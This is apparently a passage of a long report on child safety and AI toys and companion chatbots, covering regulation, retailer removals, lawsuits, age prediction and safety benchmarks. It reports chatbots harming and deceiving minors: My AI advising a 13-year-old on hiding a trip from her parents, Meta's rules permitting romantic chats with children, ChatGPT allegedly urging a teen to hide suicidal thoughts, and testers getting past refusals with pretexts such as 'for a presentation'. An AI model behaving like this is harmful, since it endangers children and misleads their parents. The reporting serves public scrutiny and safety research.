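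The law may also keep some useful products from children. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which talking to a chatbot improved the results of primary-school pupils learning English as a foreign language. Common Sense Media found that the toys could encourage curious children to ask questions, and that some made up stories around a child's name or interests. But the language study used classroom software, and neither finding shows that a talking companion teaches better than a book or a parent. The law is aimed at companion toys, and a teaching tool that doesn't try to be the child's friend could offer much of the same benefit.

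Whether the pause is reasonable depends partly on which harm it is meant to prevent. If the concern is explicit or dangerous answers, the state could instead require toys to pass an independent test with long conversations and a maximum error rate. Toys that passed could stay on sale, but the test would need repeating whenever the toymaker changed the model, which it can do on a server without changing the toy. If the concern is that a four-year-old will treat a chatbot as a friend, a better content filter does not help, and a pause gives researchers time to find out how such friendships affect children. But the toys will be used less in California, so researchers will have less to study there.

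Age limits in toy law also depend on what the manufacturer says the toy is for. In November 2026, more than 155 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay about over 50 AI toys they had found on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Many of the listings promoted the toys for children as young as three but gave an age range of 16 to 18 in the product settings. Common Sense Media had seen toys labelled 13 and over whose advertisements showed children aged three to eight. A regulator who relied on the stated age would miss these products, so regulators also have to consider the advertising and design.

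### What the retailers removed

A year earlier, these toys were a smaller business in the United States. In November 2025, NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* described them as mostly sold online and more popular in Asia, although some had begun to reach American shops. By late 2026, large retailers were selling enough of them to influence what children could buy.

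Retailers' early removals followed individual reports. After NBC News asked about the Contixo cat, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their websites, while Amazon kept selling it for the time being. A few days later, Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the products flagged in a watchdog's report. This is a blocklist of toys, and it depends on someone outside the company buying a toy, talking to it long enough to find a problem and publishing the result.

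Walmart says it also blocks AI-powered and internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements, but the Contixo cat had been on sale through its website. Either the cat had met the requirements or Walmart had failed to block it, and neither explanation would reassure a parent who assumed someone had checked the toys Walmart lists.

When the coalition's letter arrived on November 23, Amazon said only that outside sellers had to follow the law and that it supported work on guardrails. By December 2 it was removing AI toys from brands it had not approved, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*. Brands now need Amazon's approval to sell AI toys there and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements.

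Fairplay, which had organised earlier campaigns against YouTube and Instagram, listed Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo among the brands whose toys had disappeared from Amazon. The list includes the brand that PIRG thought had the most consistent guardrails, as well as two whose toys had failed on explicit content. This makes sense if Amazon removed everything first and checked it afterwards. It also means shoppers can't treat a toy's disappearance as evidence that it gave bad answers.

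The new rule reverses Amazon's default for toys that nobody has examined, which is better than waiting for the next report. But Amazon approves the brand, which may sell several toys and change the model behind any of them after approval, much as developers could change their Alexa skills. Rachel Franz, a programme director at Fairplay, told Giella that a few AI toys had already "slipped through the cracks" and that it was unclear how Amazon would decide which brands to approve. She wanted the process to be public and to involve experts in child development.

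A rule at one shop also doesn't cover toys sold elsewhere. FoloToy was selling Kumma from its own website in 2025, so Amazon's approval rule would not have affected families who bought the bear there. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that eBay had not followed Amazon by early December. Amazon continued to sell AI companions marketed to adults.

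## Companion chatbots: My AI, Character.AI and Meta AI

A companion chatbot holds a continuing, personal conversation with its user, often in the role of a friend or a fictional character. It uses much the same technology as the AI toys, but its users are mostly teenagers and adults, who talk to it alone on a phone and may keep one conversation going for months. In a Common Sense Media survey that Senator Markey's office quoted in a 2025 letter to Meta, 72% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot at least once.

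### Why word and topic filters fit companionship poorly

A filter that looks for certain words or topics usually judges one message at a time. This works reasonably well for a question about where to find matches, because the answer is either safe to give a child or it isn't. It works less well for role-play, where the meaning of a sentence depends on the story around it. "I will never let you leave" could come from a dragon guarding a castle or from a jealous boyfriend, and a teenager can ask the same chatbot to play either. A company that blocks all threats and romance also blocks stories like *Romeo and Juliet*, but if it allows them in fiction, anyone can get around the filter by starting with "let's pretend".

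Attachment is even harder for a filter to detect because, as with posts in a feed, the harm may come from repetition. "I missed you today" is harmless once, but may not be the two-hundredth time a chatbot says it to a lonely 14-year-old who has stopped seeing friends. In Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX centre called AI companionship a distorted relationship, in which users can craft a perfect persona that has no needs of its own. Unlike a human friend, who eventually gets tired or has homework to do, a chatbot will keep talking all night unless its maker sets a limit.

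Children may also tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. Kurian, whose "empathy gap" argument also covered Alexa's penny challenge, drew on research in which children told a friendly-looking robot more about their mental health than they told an adult, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'*. A plain refusal is therefore risky. A filter that blocks the subject of self-harm prevents a dangerous answer, but it also turns away a child who may not try anyone else.

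Software could judge the whole conversation instead, but it would have to distinguish a teenager in distress from one who has spent weeks writing a horror story, and most long, dark conversations are probably fiction. When the software did find a problem, the company would have no obvious remedy comparable to deleting a video, because ending the conversation takes away something the user may have come to depend on.

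### My AI: a chatbot added to an app full of teenagers

Snap released My AI in its messaging app, Snapchat, on 27 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT technology, and Snap pinned it to the top of the chat tab, where users talk to their friends (Papachristou, 2023). Snap gave it a "unique tone and personality" and suggested asking it for dinner recipes or a haiku about cheese. At first only paying subscribers had access, but Snap gave it to all users in April.

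Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a US group critical of the technology industry, signed up as a 13-year-old girl and told My AI about a trip with a 31-year-old man. According to a post by his colleague Tristan Harris (2023), My AI advised the girl on how to lie to her parents about the trip and how to make losing her virginity on her 13th birthday special. WSVN's *Hyper personalization or creepy* quotes its suggestion of "setting the mood with candles or music".

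Like Alexa's request to see what a four-year-old was wearing, that suggestion contains no explicit words and would be ordinary if said to an adult. It was dangerous because of the girl's age and the man's, which had come up elsewhere in the conversation.

The Washington Post ran a similar test, posing as a 15-year-old. Fast Company Middle East's *Snapchat’s AI could be the creepiest chatbot yet* reports that My AI offered advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis, though it noted that the activities might be illegal, and offered to write the teenager's school essay. A woman who spoke to WSVN had told the chatbot she was 13 and asked whether they were allowed to talk. The chatbot, which had just claimed to be 26, replied, "Age is just a number." Plugged In's *My AI* recounts that Senator Michael Bennet wrote to Snap about the chatbot's advice on lying to parents.

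In April 2023 Snap announced that My AI would use the date of birth on a user's account, even if the user never mentioned their age. Snap also planned to show parents whether their teenagers were using the chatbot, and later let parents switch it off. Using the date of birth was sensible, since Snap already had it, but it would not have fixed these failures. In all three tests the user's age had come up in the conversation, and My AI still answered much as it would have answered an adult.

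Snap also said that only 0.01% of My AI's replies had broken its rules. In June it reported that users had sent the chatbot more than 10 billion messages. If each message got one reply, 0.01% would be about a million replies, though most of them would have gone to adults. The percentage also depends on what Snap counted as a violation. Snap said the most common violation was My AI repeating a user's bad language, which suggests that its reviewers were looking at words, and it is unclear whether they would have counted the advice about candles.

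The complaints continued after the changes. The OECD's *Snapchat AI Chatbot Poses as Adult, Suggests Meeting 13-Year-Old Girl* (2023), an entry in a monitor that collects press reports about AI, covers stories from September 2023. My AI cannot meet anyone, so the girl was in no danger from the chatbot. But a 13-year-old who gets used to such invitations from a friendly stranger may be less wary of the next stranger, who could be a person.

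Regulators acted slowly and mostly on other grounds. In October 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the privacy risks to children before launching My AI. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap revised its assessment. In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about the chatbot's alleged risks to young users to the Justice Department, which did not establish that Snap had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, dissented from the referral. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over My AI, more than two years after the first tests.

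### Character.AI: user-made characters and the Garcia case

Character.AI let users design their own characters, whereas Snap had designed one for everyone. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google employees, founded the company in 2021 and opened the service to the public in 2022. A user gives a chatbot a name and a description, often of a celebrity or a fictional character, and the company's model plays the part. The replies often describe the character's gestures and facial expressions, as in a novel. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report, says the company reached a valuation of $1 billion within little more than a year.

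Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned that young people might come across unsuitable characters because anyone could make one. Checking characters in advance would have helped only partly, because a reviewer can learn little about later conversations from a few harmless sentences of description. Amazon had a similar difficulty with Alexa skills, although developers had at least written the lines those skills spoke.

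Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. According to Futurism's summary of the claims, she alleged that the company had recklessly released chatbots that sexually and emotionally abused her son, leading to obsessive use, mental suffering and his death. The complaint says he had become attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and had told it about suicidal thoughts. Their last messages, as quoted in the complaint, were affectionate and did not mention suicide.

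If the complaint is accurate, simple software could have recognised his earlier messages and offered help, but his last messages were alarming only to a reader who remembered the earlier ones.

In her testimony to a US Senate committee, Garcia also objected to the product's design, criticising a memory feature that in her view captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). Like the maker of the toy robot Miko 3, Character.AI was selling companionship, so it had little reason to limit what its characters remembered.

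Other families later sued the company, accusing it of giving their children sexual content or of encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that one family alleged a chatbot had encouraged a teenager to kill his parents. It also covers a lawsuit that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing mainly that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including claims that Google was liable for its alleged part in developing the technology. The Free Speech Center reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She did accept that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' output.

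Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists product liability and wrongful death among Garcia's claims. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The plaintiff in the March 2026 social media trial used a similar distinction to get around Section 230. But Character.AI's users wrote only the characters' descriptions, and the company's own model wrote the replies.

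The distinction is even harder to apply to a chatbot than to a feed. A chatbot's tendency to flirt or flatter is part of its design, but it exists only in the sentences the model produces. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a US free-speech group, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The objection to the short reasoning is fair, but the older cases mostly concerned works that were the same for everyone, such as songs and films, while a chatbot writes each reply for one person and can react to what that person has just confided.

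Lawyers on Garcia's side celebrated in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) after a judge allowed the case to continue past a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge asks whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, and does not decide whether they are. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell Setzer's death. By contrast, the inquest into Molly Russell's death did produce a finding about the cause.

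### From guardrails to a ban on open-ended chat

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company also added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources. In December 2024 it announced parental controls and a separate, more cautious model for users under 18. With each of these changes, the company tried to make conversations safer while keeping the product available to teenagers.

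In October 2025 the company gave that up and announced that, from 25 November, users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would limit these conversations to two hours a day until then, lowering the limit over the following weeks, and would introduce a new age-assurance system to sort users into age groups. Teenagers could still use the characters to make stories and videos.

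One reason Character.AI gave for banning minors from open-ended chat was that regulators and others had asked how such chat might affect teenagers even if the content controls worked perfectly. It was unusual for a company to concede that this was an open question, and the concession helps explain why Character.AI changed who could use the product instead of improving the filter again. With a ban, nobody has to decide how many affectionate messages are too many, but the company has to know which users are minors. A teenager who passes as an adult gets the adult version, which has less protection than the teen model had offered.

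The company was also facing several lawsuits and an inquiry by Senate Democrats, so it had other reasons to act. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNBC that the ban was "a bold step forward". The ban came about three years after the service opened.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" without saying how much each had cost. The lawsuits must have mattered, but the company was also competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, both founders had returned to Google, and Anand had left for Disney the month before the filing. Neither unsafe chatbots nor the ban on teenagers alone explains the bankruptcy.

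On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults' chat histories will move with the platform, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not.

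That promise covers only the minors whom Character.AI has identified. If a 15-year-old's account lists an age of 25 and the age-assurance system has not caught it, the new owner will get the account and everything in it. The buyer has also committed, in general terms, to maintaining the company's safety standards. Character.AI did not say in the announcement whether those standards include the ban on open-ended chat for minors.

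### Meta AI: a rule that allowed romantic conversation with children

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story. They barred chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play and from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but one example allowed a chatbot to praise an eight-year-old's body in intimate language. Facebook and Instagram do not admit eight-year-olds, so Meta's staff had written a far too permissive rule for children who were not supposed to be on those platforms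 at all.

Meta's staff and contractors used the document to decide what was acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. Under its standards, a contractor who reviewed a reply in which a chatbot flirted with a 14-year-old should have marked it as acceptable, and a classifier trained on such labels would have let similar replies through. Even a filter that applied the standards perfectly would have allowed the conversation, and it would have passed a test based on those standards.

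According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rule, as had the company's chief ethicist. The document also contains a note that the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" output. This may partly explain the approval. Someone who has to define the worst reply a company will tolerate is likely to look for the point where a reply becomes indefensible, and may never ask whether a parent would want a child to read the replies just short of it. But this is a guess, and it is hard to see how several departments could read the examples and find them defensible.

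Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. If Stone was right about the policies, Meta's detailed manual allowed some conversations that its general rule forbade, and the people training a chatbot would normally follow the manual.

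The document can't show how often Meta's chatbots behaved this way with real teenagers, but The Wall Street Journal had already reported that they flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenage users. Readers could have blamed a weak filter for this. Reuters' reporting, which later won Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham a Pulitzer Prize, showed that the company had approved the behaviour in writing, something a parent's screenshots could not have established.

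Senator Edward Markey had written to Meta about its chatbots as early as September 2023. Within weeks of the Reuters story, Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway announced "interim changes" and admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. The chatbots would stop discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, who would also lose access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

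In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to block individual AI characters or all of them, and see which topics their teenagers were discussing. They said teenagers could already talk only to a limited group of characters about subjects like education, sports and hobbies. Three months later, before the parental controls for characters were available, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all characters worldwide. The suspension also applies to users who say they are adults but whom Meta's software flags as suspected teenagers.

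Meta said it was pausing teen access to its AI characters while it built a better version of them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) noted that the announcement came the week before a Los Angeles trial over the alleged harms of Meta's apps to children was due to start. The new version and the trial could both have been reasons for the pause, and the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

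Teenagers kept access to the Meta AI assistant, which the 2025 standards had also covered. A general assistant can play a character if asked, so protecting teenagers who use it still depends on guardrails. In July 2026 Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it added controls to the Meta AI app that show parents the topics of their children's chats but not the text (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Keeping the text private is reasonable, since a teenager who expects a parent to read everything may stop asking for help. But a list of topics has the same weakness as a topic filter, because "relationships" could mean an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* or a romance with the chatbot.

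### California's SB 243 and the broader bill

California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the narrower one, SB 243, that October. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) summarises its requirements. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it isn't one. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must warn that the product may not suit some minors.

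When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them of this every three hours and suggest a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit content. The law lets people sue operators without waiting for the state to act.

The ban on explicit content would probably have covered the worst replies in these cases, but not My AI's suggestion of candles or most of the romantic conversation that Meta's standards allowed. The reminders may help a child who believes the chatbot is a person, but a teenager can know that a character is software and still be attached to it. When Sewell Setzer was using Character.AI, it already displayed a notice that its characters' remarks were made up. A three-hour interval is also long. If the clock restarts with each session, a teenager who chats for two hours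 every night would never see the reminder.

Because the extra duties depend on what the operator knows, a company could benefit from not finding out how old its users are. Another California law, AB 1043, should make that harder from January 2027. It requires people to enter an age when they set up a device, and the device then passes an age range to apps. Nobody has to prove the age with a document, so a child who sets up their own phone can still enter a false age.

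Newsom vetoed the broader bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. It also covered chatbots that prioritized user engagement over preventing those harms, which came closer to addressing the problem of attachment than anything in SB 243. Newsom thought the restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products, and that young people would need to learn to use AI.

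He was probably right about the effect on companion chatbots. An LLM that gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 conversations is still foreseeably capable of giving one, and no company could show that its chatbot never would. As with the toys, an independent test with a maximum error rate would have been easier to meet and to enforce. The bill's supporters could answer that nobody had shown these products to be safe for children, so withholding them for the time being was no great loss.

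Character.AI reached much the same conclusion about its own product about two weeks after the veto, and Meta suspended its characters for teenagers in January. Neither decision binds competitors, and either company can reverse its own. In September 2026 Newsom signed the four-year pause on toys with companion chatbots, but a 13-year-old in California can still legally use a companion chatbot on a phone.

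## ChatGPT: from an age limit in the terms to a teen mode

ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a companion app, but teenagers confide in it too. OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. The company originally set one standard for how ChatGPT should behave with all users and added protections for known minors only as the product grew, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

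In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of what a 13-year-old could get from ChatGPT. ChatGPT checked neither age nor parental consent at sign-up, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the report. The researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, and when ChatGPT refused a request, they could get past the refusal with an excuse such as "for a presentation". They also sent 60 prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's interface for developers. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, according to Commbox's *Fake friend*. All the prompts concerned mental health, eating disorders or drugs, and the developer interface may lack some of the app's protections, so 53% is a poor estimate of how often teenagers saw harmful replies in ordinary use.

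### The Raine lawsuit and long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family.

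According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. Yet no system ended a conversation or alerted his parents. If the parents are right, OpenAI had software that could detect the danger but had not connected that software to anything that would intervene, much as Meta's AI assistant detected self-harm searches that Instagram's search filter let through.

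The software also missed the risk in the last photograph he uploaded, scoring it 0% for self-harm, although months of discussion in the account would have made the photograph's meaning clear to a person.

OpenAI contested the suit. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, complained that the company was accusing Adam of violating its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). On his account, OpenAI's defence relied partly on terms that had done little to protect a teenager.

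OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In the company's example, ChatGPT names a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of a message and that it was adjusting their thresholds.

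Single-question tests cannot detect this weakness. The Raines' lawyers point out that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when OpenAI asked it one question at a time. When OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several exchanges, it scored 73.5%. The second test may also have contained harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Still, OpenAI could learn little from the perfect score about how the model would respond to a user who, according to the complaint, eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with it.

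OpenAI's later figures are hard to compare. After an update to GPT-5, the company reported that the model was more than 95% reliable even in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, OpenAI reported a further 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long conversations, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). If that means the share of safe responses grew by half, it was at most two-thirds before the update. A parent who read only the first figure would have thought the problem nearly solved. The figures could both be correct, because OpenAI built the second test from especially difficult cases.

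The May update also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about signs of serious risk. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can draw on them in later conversations. Without these notes, ChatGPT would not connect a user's ambiguous question on Thursday with their mention of suicide on Monday. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses in self-harm cases spread over several conversations improved by 39%.

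OpenAI's summaries, like the Character.AI memory feature that Megan Garcia criticised, record a user's mental state, but OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says they are not for personalisation. A chatbot with no memory would be less likely to become a confidant but worse at detecting that a user is deteriorating.

### Parental controls

In September 2025, a month after the lawsuit, OpenAI let parents link their accounts to those of teenagers aged 13 to 17. A linked parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice, memory and image generation. OpenAI also alerts the parent if its systems detect signs that the teenager may be in acute distress. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that parents can't read the conversations.

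According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, a teenager must agree to linking and can unlink at any time, although OpenAI then tells the parent. A teenager who is hiding something from a parent is probably less likely to agree. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a research arm of Common Sense Media, argues that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Most parents who knew about the controls on Amazon's Alexa did not use them, which supports this argument.

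Zhu tested OpenAI's parental controls with a simulated teenager's account in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, an evaluation for the Family Online Safety Institute. Some safeguards worked, but Zhu found gaps in age assurance, delays before controls took effect, and exposure to risky content. OpenAI had warned that its guardrails were "not foolproof", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*.

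### How age prediction works and what its errors cost

A teenager who gave an adult's age at sign-up got none of these protections. On 20 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would use a model to estimate which accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the model's inputs as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help pages also list the general topics a user discusses.

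If the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, romantic role-play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI says it applies the same restrictions when it is unsure of someone's age. An adult placed in the teen version can leave it by submitting a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

Age prediction classifies people instead of material, and the signals it uses overlap between teenagers and adults. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may ask about the same essay at the same hour, and a new account has little history to analyse. Wherever OpenAI sets the threshold, some teenagers will get the adult version and some adults will get the teen version.

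The first error may be common. The system at times classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so an error rate of 12% would misclassify about 12 million of them. Fewer should miss out on protection, since many teenagers give their real age and don't depend on the prediction.

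TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adult subscribers who were wrongly placed in the teen version and resented having to send a selfie or an identity document to leave it. If ChatGPT had 900 million adult users and wrongly classed 2% of them as minors, 18 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

Schools with web filters probably heard more about pages the filter missed than about pages it blocked by mistake. With age prediction, an adult who is wrongly restricted complains and may cancel a subscription, but a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has no reason to report it. OpenAI therefore has a commercial incentive to tolerate mistaking teenagers for adults, even though its stated policy is to restrict users when it is unsure of their age.

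The harm from mistaking a teenager for an adult also depends on what the adult version contains. OpenAI had planned to launch an "Adult Mode" with erotic text conversations in the first quarter of 2026. Its wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed the plan in January, partly because it expected minors to find ways in. In early March OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said the mode was still coming. If it launches, the same 12% error rate would expose teenagers to much more unsuitable material.

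### How much a known age changes the answers

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tests how much a model changes its answers when it has information about the user's age. Its benchmark, KIDBench, contains 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, each in three versions. The first has no sign of who is asking. The second adds details that suggest a child, such as a school friend's drawing. The third pairs the plain question with a statement to the model that it is responding to a child aged 7 to 11.

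Another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitable language and emotional support. In all 13 models, hints that the user was a child raised scores, by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. The models could therefore adapt to children fairly well, but often did not unless told to.

Part of the gain comes from the scoring. The judge marked every reply as if it were for a child aged 7 to 11, even when nothing in the question suggested one, so a good answer for an adult lost points. It rated 88% of the replies to the plain questions as unsuited to a child's stage of development. Hints of a child reduced the share of replies that enabled harm or inappropriately escalated a situation only from 13.5% to 10.2%. Information about age seems to improve tone and explanation more reliably than it removes dangerous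 advice.

The researchers also ran five-exchange conversations in which a model played the child. The quality of replies often fell as the conversation went on, by as much as 0.96 points from the first reply in the worst-affected model. Telling the tested model the child's age raised its scores but did not significantly slow the decline. Most of the decline came from vaguer refusals and less emotional support, and there was no general increase in harmful content. The problem OpenAI described is different and may appear only after many more messages.

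Simulated children make large tests easier to run and avoid exposing real children to harmful replies, but they may not behave like real ones. Human reviewers considered 70% of a sample of the simulated child's questions clearly childlike and 4% not childlike at all. A real child may also misunderstand an answer in ways that a model would not imitate. Arif and colleagues used one AI judge for the main scores and had not calibrated it against experts' scores. KIDBench also covers children too young to use ChatGPT under OpenAI's terms, though some use it anyway.

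Arif and colleagues describe other benchmarks that test different parts of the problem. KORA simulates conversations with children of several ages and compares a model's default behaviour with its behaviour when told to respond to a child. CAREBench covers risks such as grooming, manipulation and emotional dependency.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec, with a section for users under 18. The updated section bars the model from suggesting that it has personal feelings for a young user, claiming consciousness, or engaging in first-person sexual or violent role-play with minors, even if it isn't graphic. These rules are much stricter than the internal standards that had let Meta's chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Because OpenAI published them, outsiders can check whether ChatGPT follows them.

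On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, instructions and classifiers within the existing app and models. ChatGPT turns them on for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI estimates to be under 18. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off. OpenAI also promised break reminders, parental alerts about eating disorders and a study mode that guides students through their homework (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Most of these protections require no action from a parent, which is a clear improvement on the 2025 controls.

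The Youth AI Safety Institute had tested teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

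Some of the safeguards did work. ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual role-play requests in the tests, before and after the launch. It generally did not supply self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and it refused to help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. Clinical reviewers thought much of its mental health advice was sound. Its answers about puberty, friendships and coming out were generally suitable.

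### Referrals to help in a crisis

The institute sent 390 mental health prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. Three psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
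| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT offered no resource in 26% of the cases that called for one, up from 23% before. The difference is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance. The number of replies that included a hotline fell from about 66 to 46, which is less likely to be chance. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the institute acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of such a change from that of the teen mode.

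Results varied widely by subject, which the averages do not show. On depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on drug use it rose from 4% to 58%. None of the 30 prompts about attention-deficit disorder called for a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT offered one in reply to 27 of them. ChatGPT overblocked in one area and missed real crises in others, so making it more cautious on every subject would not be a good fix.

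The institute also tests for five severe harms, which it calls Red Lines, and requires a product to recognise at least 95% of clear crises. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the standard favours vigilance over precision because a miss can be fatal. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and impaired reality, which covers psychosis and mania. On suicide and self-harm, it offered a resource in 88% of the cases that called for one, the same as before the launch.

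In these failures, a distressed teenager could receive a kind, sensible reply that left out where to get help. The institute found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, so the top risk rating does not mean that it encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves.

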